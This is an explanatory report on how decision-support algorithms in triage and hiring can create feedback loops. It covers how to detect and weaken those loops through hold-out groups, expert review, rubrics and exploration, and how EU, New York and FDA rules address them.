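Suppose a nurse assigns a tool's recommended level to 80 of 100 patients. If she would have chosen that level for 78 of them anyway, the tool has probably changed little. If she would have chosen it for only 50, the tool changed at least 30 decisions. The hospital's files look the same in both cases because they contain only the recommendation and the final level. The same problem arises when a recruiter invites the people at the top of a ranked list, since she may have followed the ranking or reached the same view by reading the résumés.

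Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, sort decisions into four classes:

| Class | Matches the recommendation when it is hidden | Matches it when it is shown |
|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | Yes | Yes |
| Yielding | No | Yes |
| Contrarian | Yes | No |
| Never aligned | No | No |

How often people agree with an algorithm does not measure how much they rely on it, because they would have made some of the same decisions without its recommendation. Comparing similar cases with and without the recommendation helps. Suppose decisions match the recommendation in 50 of 100 cases when people don't see it, and in 80 of 100 when they do. Then yielding decisions, which match only because people saw the recommendation, outnumber contrarian ones, which differ only because people saw it, by 30. Wang and Baiocchi assume for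 this kind of calculation that nobody is contrarian, which would make 30 the number of yielding decisions. That is a strong assumption in hiring, where participants in one German experiment seemed to choose against the software's advice. If 10 decisions were contrarian, 40 would be yielding.

### Copying that looks like accuracy

Agreement between nurses and a tool becomes more misleading when a hospital uses it to score the tool. In this invented example, a tool classifies patients as urgent or not urgent and is right about 80% of them. Nurses working alone are also right about 80%, and their errors are unrelated to the tool's. The hospital measures the tool's accuracy against the urgency levels nurses record. In the first year the nurses ignore the tool, and in each later year they copy it for another quarter of patients.

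Without copying, the tool and the nurse agree when both are right (64% of patients) or both are wrong (4%), so the tool's measured accuracy is 68%. If nurses copy it for a share *c* of patients, the measured accuracy is

$$c + (1-c)\times 0.68.$$

| Year | Patients for whom nurses copy the tool | Tool's measured accuracy | Tool's true accuracy | True accuracy of the recorded levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
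| 1 | 0% | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 75% | 92% | 80% | 80% |

In the fourth year the tool is still wrong about 20 patients in 100, but the hospital counts 16 of those errors as successes because they match the recorded levels.

The same arithmetic can hide a bias. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the tool is right about 90% of patients in A and 70% in B, while nurses alone are right about 80% of both. The figures in the table don't change, but the gap in the tool's measured accuracy between the groups falls from 12 points to 3, so an auditor might conclude that the tool had become fairer. Meanwhile, the nurses adopt the tool's errors, and the levels they record, which are the labels for the next model, go from being equally accurate for both groups to being 15 points less accurate for B than for A.

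The example assumes that nurses copy good and bad advice equally often. If they copied mostly good advice, the true accuracy of their levels would also rise, and the hospital could not tell from the measured figure which case it was in. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, lists inflated performance figures among the risks of models that influence their own data.

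Scoring the tool against later illness or death avoids the copying, but treatment affects those outcomes, and a model's AUC can rise while patients do worse. A panel of experts who see neither the recommendation nor the nurse's level provides a cleaner standard, but it is expensive, so a hospital would probably use it only for a sample of cases.

### Outside changes and undisclosed updates

Developers usually monitor a model for concept drift, a change over time in the cases it receives or in how their features relate to outcomes. Much of this drift has nothing to do with the model. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee uses a model that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, in the first year staff typically had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In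 February 2021 the number jumped to 136 because the hospital had started applying the model to a much broader population. Among the original kind of patients, it was only 22. Someone who saw only the monthly figures could easily have blamed the model.

If a hospital's readmissions begin to fall relative to the number a model predicted, care may have improved or the model may have become less accurate. If the hospital used the predictions to plan follow-up visits, those visits may also have prevented some readmissions. Similarly, if a retrained hiring tool recommends more women, the cause may be a new job advertisement that attracted different applicants rather than the retraining.

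Automatic drift detectors do not solve this problem. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) describes detection as a one-sided problem, in which detectors respond only to significant increases in error. In the nurses' example, the measured error falls from 32% to 8%, so such a detector would raise no alarm.

An alarm also doesn't identify its cause. *What Changed?* (2026) recommends retraining if the link between features and outcomes has changed, and remedies such as reweighting the data if only the mix of cases has changed. Feedback loops are an exception, because warnings that save patients do change the link between features and outcomes, but retraining on the results can make the next model worse. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) sorts drift by its cause instead, and finds in simulations that different causes leave different patterns in the data. *Designing monitoring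 strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that a hospital must define what it monitors in causal terms, because that definition determines which data and assumptions it needs.

Organisations that buy a model may not know when its developer retrained it or on what data. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes inadequate documentation of how vendors trained clinical models, along with licences that can forbid hospitals to update them locally. Some developers are more open. For example, the American College of Surgeons announces updates to its surgical risk calculator in an on-screen banner. Without the date of each version, a hospital that sees more patients at level 4 from March onwards cannot tell whether the cause is a new model, milder winter illnesses or nurses' growing trust in the tool.

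### Testing whether predictions change later data

One way to separate a model's influence from other drift is to vary the predictions on purpose. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a method called CheckerBoard. On a job site, it could work as follows:

- The operator divides applicants into bands by years of experience.
- For the first 1,000 applications, the site rates applicants in alternate bands as good matches and the rest as poor ones, whatever their files contain.
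- For the next 1,000 it swaps the ratings, and it keeps swapping.
- A statistical test then compares how the share of each kind of applicant changed within these periods. If favourably rated applicants become more common whichever band they belong to, the ratings are influencing who applies.

In simulations with 100,000 cases, the method usually found strong feedback but often missed weak feedback, especially when the periods were short. When there was no feedback, it raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the settings. A rate near 20% is far too high for the 1% significance level that Gower-Winter and colleagues used, though they consider the false alarm rate low.

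One existing detector, which monitors a model's error, missed every simulated loop because the feedback lowered that error. Another, which monitors the incoming data, found most loops when paired with a model that caused them, but it cannot distinguish loops from other causes of drift. Once a loop reaches a stable point, the data stop changing, so there is no drift left to detect. A hospital that starts looking after ten years may therefore find nothing, even if the loop has shaped all its current records.

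Gower-Winter and colleagues tested a detection method by adding artificial feedback to real data on loans, drinking water and card fraud, because no real dataset with known feedback was available. The method worked well on the first two but failed on card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases were positive, so it may fail on rare medical outcomes. It also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which a hospital could hardly use for triage. It is designed to detect changes in which cases arrive, not nurses copying a tool's output while the mix of patients stays the same.

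### What each comparison can identify

Most organisations will rely on simpler comparisons, each of which answers a narrower question.

| Design | What it can identify | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The total change since the tool arrived | Anything else that changed, such as staff or patients |
| Randomising cases | The difference between assisted and unaided decisions by people who make both | People apply what they learned from the tool to unaided cases |
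| Randomising clinicians or sites | The effect of having the tool throughout rather than never | Colleagues influence one another, and a few sites give imprecise results |
| Recording a judgement first | How far people change their minds when they see a recommendation | Earlier recommendations may already have shaped the first judgement |
| Hold-out group | Decisions and outcomes in cases without a recommendation | Staff may have learned from the tool elsewhere |

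Asking people to record a judgement before they see the algorithm's output comes closest to showing what they would have decided without it, and takes only a few seconds per case. But a researcher who counts only how often people change their answers can miss slow changes, such as the drift in people's first answers in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces. Committing to an answer may also make people more reluctant to change it, so they may rely on the algorithm more in ordinary use than in the study.

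### When people learn from the tool

Randomising cases seems the natural choice, because each nurse serves as her own comparison. Wang and Baiocchi show why it can mislead when people use a tool repeatedly. They define four effects on the outcome of a given decision. Write *Y*(past, now) for the average outcome, where 1 means with the tool and 0 means without it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{global effect} &= Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)\\
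\text{immediate effect} &= Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)\\
\text{habituation effect} &= Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)\\
\text{skilling effect} &= Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)
\end{aligned}$$

The global effect is the difference between always having the tool and never having it. It is the sum of the immediate effect, which is the change when someone first uses the tool, and the habituation effect, which is the further change after long use. The skilling effect is the difference in unaided decisions between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it, so it shows whether using the tool has made those decisions better or worse.

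In this example with invented numbers, the outcome is the triage gap, or how much more often nurses underrate the urgency of one group's patients than of equally ill patients from another. The gap is 10 points for nurses who have never used the tool, 13 when they first use it and 16 after long use. If the hospital then removes the tool, the gap falls to 14. The tool's global effect is therefore 6 points of added bias, 3 immediate and 3 from habituation. The skilling effect is 4 points, the difference between the gap after removal and the original 10.

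Now suppose the hospital randomises cases so that each nurse sees a recommendation for half of her patients, and that half the exposure produces half the habituation and skilling effects. The gap is 14.5 points in assisted cases and 12 in unaided ones, so the tool appears to add 2.5 points of bias, less than half of the true 6. The estimate is too low because the nurses carry some of the tool's bias into the unaided cases and have not fully adapted to the tool in the assisted ones.

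Wang and Baiocchi prove that a simple comparison of randomised cases gives the wrong global effect whenever outcomes steadily improve or worsen with each additional assisted case. They also calculate the error for three kinds of adaptation, assuming that unaided decisions are unaffected. In one, people agree with the tool more often the longer they use it. If the tool is right 80% of the time, half of the cases are assisted and full exposure raises agreement by 20 percentage points, a long trial understates the tool's benefit to accuracy by 6 points. If people instead tire of false alarms and ignore a tool that is usually right, the trial overstates the benefit.

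Researchers rarely check for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials in which people used an algorithm more than once. Only 51 examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with exposure or lingered afterwards. An AI tool did much of the screening and one person corrected the extracted data, so the counts may be slightly off.

The recommended design is the stepped double wedge, which randomly assigns clinicians to four groups. One group has the tool throughout, one never has it, one starts without it and receives it at staggered times, and one starts with it and loses it at staggered times. In the third month, for example, researchers can measure the immediate effect by comparing nurses who have just received the tool with nurses who have not yet had it. They can measure the skilling effect by comparing nurses who have just lost the tool with the same nurses who have not yet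 had it.

This design needs many clinicians, because each comparison uses only some of them. In simulations where agreement with the tool grew over time, the design estimated the global effect with less total error than randomising cases only when there were more than about 3,700 clinicians if the growth was weak, 830 if it was moderate, or 175 if it was strong. A hospital that wants to estimate only the global effect can do so more efficiently by giving half of its clinicians the tool throughout and the other half no tool. If clinicians influence one another or compete for the same beds, Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites.

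The tool must stay the same during such a trial, so the trial measures how people change but not what retraining adds. The trial also needs people who have never used the tool, so a hospital has to plan it before launch.

### How large a hold-out group should be

A hold-out group keeps a model's scores from influencing the data used to retrain it. Doctors receive no score for these patients but can offer them every treatment, and developers train the next model on these patients alone. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) points out that patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute. Doctors may have left them untreated because the score was low or because they noticed something reassuring, so these patients may differ from others with similar files.

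If the group is too small, the next model is inaccurate for everyone else. If it is too large, many patients go without a useful score. For *N* patients, of whom *n* are in the hold-out group, the total cost is

$$k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n),$$

where *k*₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on *n* cases.

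Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best group size was 10,271, or 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method gave 13,313, but the expected number of cases was almost the same (8,164 compared with 8,172), so the exact size matters little. They advise choosing a group slightly too large over one too small. The estimates rest partly on synthetic data because the original patient records were not public.

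Small organisations need to hold out a larger share of their population. If a model's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of training cases, the best size for the held-out group grows with the square root of the population. By that rule, a population of 4,000 would need a held-out group of about 1,000, or a quarter.

These sizes are also chosen to keep total cost low, not to detect bias. A minority that makes up 5% of the pregnancies would contribute about 514 women to the group of 10,271. At the overall rate of 2.4%, about 12 of them would develop pre-eclampsia, too few to reveal a moderate error in the forecasts for that minority.

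Clinicians may also apply what they have learned from the score to patients in the hold-out group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are not very worried about this, because a lasting change in practice is something the next model should reflect. But it is a serious problem for anyone testing for a feedback loop, because the old model has then influenced the supposedly clean labels. Assigning whole clinics to the hold-out group reduces the problem if their staff have not used the score before.

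### Is it fair to withhold a score?

In an ordinary randomised trial, doctors do not know which treatment is better. Using a hold-out group usually means withholding from some patients a score that doctors already believe is helpful. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue that a hold-out group can still be justified, because without one every later patient may receive a less accurate score. Two of them also worked on the pre-eclampsia study, so the two papers are not independent support for the idea.

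They compare three ways to form the group. Choosing patients at random gives a representative sample but doesn't ask for their consent. Choosing whole clinics or regions at random gives neighbours the same care, but makes that care depend on where patients live. Asking for volunteers respects consent, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a model trained on them may perform badly for underrepresented groups.

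Whether a hold-out group is acceptable depends mostly on the danger to patients. Chislett and colleagues consider one defensible for a Scottish score that estimates the risk of emergency admission within a year, because family doctors treat the score as one factor among many and rarely need to act at once. They reject a hold-out group for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its forecast for hospital patients every 15 minutes and can prompt life-saving treatment. Consent would not change their view, because patients that ill cannot consent freely.

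In hiring, an employer could have recruiters read a random tenth of applications without seeing scores. The ethical objection seems weaker, since a missing score does not endanger anyone and may help applicants whom the model underrates. But the recruiters' decisions would still contain their own bias, and the employer would still observe the job performance only of the people it hired.

### Measuring bias in the labels with matched applications

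An employer's own files rarely show how biased its labels are, because older and younger applicants differ in more than age. Researchers solve this by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the characteristic they want to study. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used data from an earlier experiment of this kind, in which researchers sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. The jobs were in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security, and the applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old.

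The middle age group received 18% fewer callbacks than the youngest applicants, and the oldest group received 35% fewer. Sariola and colleagues also combined the two older groups, which had a callback rate of 14%, compared with 19% for the youngest. The applicants were equally qualified by design, so the 5-point difference directly measures bias in the labels.

They then trained models to predict callbacks, as an employer might to automate its screening. To make the training data look fair, they used a common correction that deletes older applicants without callbacks until the callback rates are equal. They compared the models' false positive rates, the share of applicants without a callback whom the model selected. On the recorded labels, one type of model had a rate 3.1 points higher for older applicants, so it appeared to favour them slightly.

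Sariola and colleagues then repaired the test labels. They estimated how much being young had raised each applicant's chances, then removed callbacks from some younger applicants and gave callbacks to some older ones until the two groups' callback rates were equal. On these labels, the same model favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points, and a neural network favoured them by 9.5. Judging by the published totals, equal rates require only about 410 changes in each age group, or 2% of all labels. So few changes can reverse the result because a model tested on the recorded labels is marked correct when it rejects an older applicant whom employers also unfairly rejected. When the researchers doubled the discrimination in the data, the difference between the first model's results on the recorded and repaired labels grew from 7.3 points to 17.1.

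The evidence that the labels are biased on average is much stronger than the evidence for which labels to repair. That choice depends on an estimate. As printed, the algorithm gives callbacks to the older applicants whom age seems to have affected least, which does not fit its stated aim and may be a misprint. The data cover only age and the first stage of hiring, and because the applicants are fictitious, nobody can observe how well they would have done the job.

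Detecting a feedback loop would require repeating the experiment. An employer could give its recruiters matched applications before it introduces a tool and again after each retraining, some with recommendations and some without. If the gap between groups of applicants grew only when recruiters saw recommendations, the tool would be the likely cause. If it also grew without them, the recruiters might have absorbed the tool's bias, or their standards might have changed for another reason. Comparing them with recruiters who had never used the tool could help show which.

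### The minimum records

To test for a loop, an organisation would need at least the following:

- **Model versions:** a stored copy of each version, the dates of its use, and a list of its training records that marks those an earlier version had influenced.
- **Recommendations:** the model's output for every case, including hold-out cases, and whether the person deciding saw it. Wang and Baiocchi point out that software can record a recommendation without displaying it.
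- **People:** a code for whoever made the decision, and how much they had used the tool before.
- **Decisions:** the final decision in every case, and a judgement made before the recommendation appeared in a random sample.
- **Actions and outcomes:** what staff did next, what happened, and which outcomes nobody could observe. Chislett and colleagues note that recording the actions is often impractical in British healthcare, so this may be the hardest item.
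- **Groups:** the characteristics needed to measure bias, stored separately from the model's inputs.
- **Outside events:** the dates of changes in staff, rules, advertising or the people the tool covers.
- **Test cases:** a fixed set with labels from experts who saw no recommendations.

Running every version of the model on the fixed test cases would show whether its bias had grown. To find out whether the loop was responsible, the developer could train two models of the same type on equal numbers of cases from the same period, one on assisted decisions and the other on the hold-out group. If the model trained on assisted decisions is clearly more biased, the earlier recommendations are the likely cause. If both are equally biased, the bias may come from the staff's own judgement or from outside events, although the tool may also have influenced how staff decided the hold-out cases.

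## Measures against the loop and what the law requires

Good records can reveal a feedback loop, but to weaken it, an organisation has to change the labels it trains the model on, what the model predicts or how people use its recommendations. Most tests of such measures cover only one of these changes and end before the model is retrained. In this section, bias means an unjustified difference between groups, except in the medical examples, where it means systematic error in a forecast.

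### Checking a sample of decisions

If staff have started to copy a triage tool, the hospital can ask experts to judge the right triage level for a random sample of patients, without showing them the tool's recommendation or the nurse's decision. Comparing the experts' answers with the recorded levels gives an estimate of the error in the labels. The developer can then correct the labels or at least stop treating them as the truth.

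Checking only the cases in which the nurse overruled the tool would save money but miss most of the errors. In the last year of the earlier invented example, nurses overruled only a fifth of the tool's errors.

The main burden is experts' time. Suppose nurses rate 10% of one group's patients and 14% of another's as less urgent than they are. The hospital would need to check about 1,000 files from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. If three doctors each spend two minutes on every file, that is 200 hours of work. A much smaller sample could show that the tool and the nurses share many errors, but not whether those errors affect one group more.

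Hiring decisions have no correct answer for a second panel to find. Its members may share the first recruiters' prejudices, and if they have used the tool, they may have absorbed some of its bias. Matched fictitious applications are a better check because the researcher knows that the applicants are equally qualified.

### Scoring applicants on stated criteria

A developer can also change the model's inputs. A model given whole applications can infer gender, and so learn any preference for men in the old decisions. Isley and colleagues replaced the text with a rubric, a list of criteria that admissions staff considered relevant. It had 396 measures, of which 335 covered academic record (such as grades in calculus), 39 the letters of recommendation, 14 the essays and 8 work history. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on each measure. The researchers then trained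 a simple model on these measures to predict the same admissions scores as before, which they had deliberately corrupted in men's favour.

When the researchers added an average of 2.5 points to men's scores and subtracted an average of 2.5 from women's, the text-based model put almost no women in its top fifth of applicants, and the average true score of that fifth fell. The rubric model gave the male and female versions of an application nearly the same score at every level of added bias, and the share of women in its top fifth stayed stable.

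Two simpler remedies did worse. Removing names, pronouns and other gender cues from the text still left enough traces for a model to predict applicants' gender with an AUC of 0.81, down from 0.996. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application guaranteed equal treatment in the paired test, but it selected fewer women and a weaker class than the rubric did. The text-based model had initially tilted against men, probably because of missing information, and removing this tilt by averaging disadvantaged well-qualified women.

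Isley and colleagues also tried giving a model both the rubric and the text. It predicted the corrupted scores better than a model given only the rubric, but the true scores worse. A developer who chose between the two models by their accuracy on past decisions would therefore pick the one that is worse at predicting the true scores.

In the recruiter calculation, a rubric that worked this well would bring the training factor *a* close to 0. If the recruiters' own bias is 4 points and their reliance is 0.5, their assisted decisions would have a bias of 2 points, compared with 3.7 with the text-based model. Nobody has tested this over several rounds of retraining.

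The result depends partly on how the researchers added the bias. They based it only on gender, so a model that cannot see gender has little chance to learn it. Real prejudice can also be tied to the criteria themselves. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service. If women do more of it and the old scores undervalue women, the model may learn to give public service too little weight. A letter of recommendation can also bring its writer's bias into the rubric.

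A good rubric also takes a lot of work. The researchers studied the evaluation guidelines, watched staff at work, took part in committee discussions and manually reviewed cases where human and automated assessments differed. An employer that hires for 50 kinds of job would have to repeat much of this for each.

### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

A rubric can't supply labels for people a firm never interviews. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) treats this as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one. Similarly, a firm that interviews only the kinds of people it has hired before learns nothing about anyone else.

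Their model adds a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's predicted chance of being hired:

$$\text{score}=\hat p(x)+1.96\,B(x).$$

Here *p̂*(*x*) is the predicted chance for a person with file *x*, and *B*(*x*) grows the more the file differs from those in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 12% and a *B* of 2 points, while another has 9% and 5 points. The first scores 15.9 and the second 18.8, so the second gets the interview. As the firm interviews more people with similar files, *B* shrinks and the score depends mainly on the prediction.

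Li and colleagues tested this on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They trained the first version on applications from 2016 and 2017, then let it choose among those from January 2018 to April 2019. For comparison, they built a standard model that ranked applicants only by their predicted chance of receiving and accepting an offer. Both models learned to predict this outcome from interviewed applicants alone. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants.

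| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |
| Exploring model without race, ethnicity or gender | 14% | – | slightly under 27% |
| Standard model with a racial quota | 19% | – | about 10% |

The exploring model selected over five times the standard model's share of Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews, but led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews. That drop is uncertain, because the difference in hiring rates between the two models was not statistically significant when the researchers followed it over time. The quota did badly because it made the model pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch of 100 applications, whether or not the batch contained a strong one.

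The firm never used these models, so their hiring rates are estimates. When a model chose someone the recruiters had turned away, Li and colleagues inferred the outcome from interviewed people with similar files. This works only if the recruiters noticed nothing that was missing from the data. That assumption is more plausible here than usual because recruiters saw only the online application. The firm also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people strict recruiters chose were no more likely to be hired than those lenient recruiters chose.

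But the label the model learns from is still the firm's own decision. If interviewers unfairly rejected Black candidates, an exploring model would collect more of those rejections and learn to predict them. Exploration can correct a shortage of data about a group, but not prejudice in the labels. In medicine, exploration is acceptable only where the experiment is harmless. A hospital might order an extra blood test for some patients whose risk is uncertain, but it could not withhold a treatment to see what happens.

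### Retraining more often, or predicting something else

Frequent retraining does not always keep a model from repeating old mistakes. Li and colleagues retrained their standard model after every 100 applicants, about 400 times in all, and it still chose few Black and Hispanic people for interviews. A model in live use might have learned somewhat faster, because theirs could learn only from people whom both it and the recruiters had chosen.

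A simulation shows the same weakness more clearly. In it, Black applicants' chances of being hired rose during the test period until every one of them would have succeeded. The exploring model soon shifted its interviews towards them. The standard model adjusted much later, because it selected so few Black applicants for interview that it had little evidence of the improvement.

Retraining a model more often speeds up the loop if its labels are decisions people made with the model's help, although newer records are useful when the outside world has changed. To weaken the loop, the developer needs information that ordinary records lack, such as data from a hold-out group or a careful estimate of the range of outcomes rejected applicants might have had.

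Where a decision changes the outcome, the developer can ask the model a different question. An ordinary model estimates a patient's chance of survival under whatever care similar patients happened to receive. Prediction under intervention estimates the chance under a stated treatment:

$$P(\text{survival}\mid x,\ \text{if treated})\quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{survival}\mid x,\ \text{if untreated}).$$

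At the hypothetical hospital that stopped treating its older patients, ordinary retraining lowered their forecast chance of survival from 50% to 30%. A model that predicts under intervention gives both figures, 50% with treatment and 30% without, and the 20-point difference is the reason to treat these patients. An employment service could likewise forecast a person's chance of finding work with and without a training course.

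These estimates are harder to get right than ordinary forecasts, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that may not be in the patients' files. Suppose half of the older patients are frail but nobody records it. Treatment raises survival from 60% to 80% for the robust patients and from 0% to 20% for the frail ones, so the benefit is 20 percentage points for both groups. If doctors treat only the robust patients, the files show 80% survival with treatment and 0% without, an apparent benefit of 80 points.

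Changing the question avoids misinterpreting the records, but the method also needs some patients of each kind to have received each treatment. A strict cut-off like the one for ECMO rules this out, so the developer would have to use older data or a randomised trial.

### The dispute over human review

Many laws and company policies rely on a person to review a model's recommendations, for good reasons. A recruiter may know that a gap in a résumé was parental leave, and a nurse can see that a patient looks worse than the vital signs suggest. An employer can hold a named person responsible for a decision. An applicant who wants to contest a rejection needs someone with the authority to reverse it, and EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions.

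The main objection is that reviewers may absorb the bias they are supposed to catch. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argue that rules requiring human involvement fall short because people cannot adequately identify and correct a model's bias. Their evidence is the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, which measured only what people did while they could see the advice. The experiments with faces and tissue samples are better evidence of absorption, because participants' own judgements shifted as well.

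Human review can still reduce bias, although the objection to it is strong. People who could adjust a suitability score removed part of its bias against Turkish applicants. Danish recruiters who searched for more candidates after seeing the software's list produced the most balanced results. Reviewers seem to help most when they have information of their own and can do more than accept or reject.

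Human review can help individuals even when it does little against systematic bias. A reviewer who reverses one unfair rejection has helped that applicant, but if she misses ten others, most of the bias remains. In a feedback loop, the ten unfair rejections she approves also become labels that appear to confirm the model. Employers and hospitals should therefore keep human review for the sake of individuals, but should not count reviewers' agreement with a model as evidence that it is fair.

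Reviewers could become more independent if they recorded a judgement before seeing the tool's recommendation, or spent part of their time on cases without a recommendation. An organisation can also ask staff who do not use the tool to review a random sample of cases. Warnings and less directive wording may help a little. Appeals probably reach too few cases to be enough on their own, as the lawsuit over nursing-home care suggests.

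### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act directly addresses feedback loops. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for selecting job applicants and triaging emergency patients. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must minimise the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" and address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

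This clearly covers software that updates itself while in use. It is less clear whether it covers a model that stays the same for a year until its developer trains a replacement on that year's records, although a loop can form just as easily that way. Article 10 partly fills this gap because it applies whether or not the system learns in use. It requires developers to examine their training data for possible biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

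Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act defines neither word. A triage tool whose measured accuracy rises because nurses copy it could appear to exceed this requirement. Much will depend on the delayed technical standards that are meant to spell out these duties.

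Neither article prescribes a test that would reveal a loop. A developer who followed Article 10 thoroughly would have to find out which training records an earlier version of the system had influenced, and that is the right first step. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but only for a minimum of six months. A firm that retrains once a year might no longer have the logs for half of its new training data.

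Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on them too much (European Commission, *Article 14*). *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on developers does not adequately address the design and context that cause over-reliance. The experiment with HR and banking professionals supports that concern, because participants knew their model could discriminate and followed it anyway. Awareness of over-reliance also would not reveal a loop unless someone measured how much staff relied on the system.

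None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A triage tool that is also a medical device could fall into both categories, so its date is less certain.

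Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The regulation does not specify whether retraining on new records counts as such a change. If retraining does not count, an employer could keep retraining an old hiring tool on decisions the tool had influenced, without the new duties ever applying. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which could include a state employment service.

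The same regulation makes it easier to look for bias. Developers and organisations that use AI may process sensitive data such as ethnicity if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This could make it difficult to compare versions of a model over the years. The European Union also requires the Commission to publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how developers should monitor high-risk systems after release. That guidance could recommend comparing models trained on assisted decisions with models trained on unaided ones, but developers will not have to use its template.

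### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

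The law sets no ratio that a tool must reach. It also lets auditors pool data from several employers, which can hide disparities in individual jobs, as happened with the pymetrics records. The audit covers only the tool's output, so it would not have found the problem that arose in managers' choices at the Swedish retailer.

An audit of this kind measures a tool at one moment, but a series of audits could raise suspicion of a loop. If the ratio for women fell from 0.95 to 0.90 and then to 0.86 over three years, a loop could explain the decline, but so could a change in who applied. To tell them apart, the auditor would need the date of each retraining and some decisions that recruiters made without the tool, neither of which the law requires.

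Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the right place. Applicants are poorly placed to complain about a feedback loop anyway, since they see only their own result.

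### Planned updates to medical AI in the United States

American rules for medical devices come closer to addressing successive versions of a model. Normally, a manufacturer needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device. Since the end of 2022, the law has allowed it to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes, such as retraining the model on data from new patients, without applying again.

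Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a plan should contain a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. The FDA can therefore examine the retraining process before any retraining happens, whereas New York's auditors see only the results.

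The test data determine whether a plan would reveal a loop. If a manufacturer compares each yearly version of a triage tool with the levels nurses assigned that year, and nurses increasingly copy the tool, their agreement will help every update meet the plan's targets. Testing each version on the same set of cases, labelled independently by experts, would expose growing errors. The FDA asks in its guidance how a manufacturer will establish the correct answers, so it could insist on such a test, but it leaves the choice of method largely to the manufacturer.

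Some hospital software falls outside these rules. American law does not count certain decision-support programs as medical devices if doctors can review the basis for a recommendation and do not have to rely primarily on it. Lawmakers thus assume that a doctor who can check a recommendation will remain independent of it. If doctors come to rely on such a program anyway, a hospital could retrain it on their decisions without FDA review.
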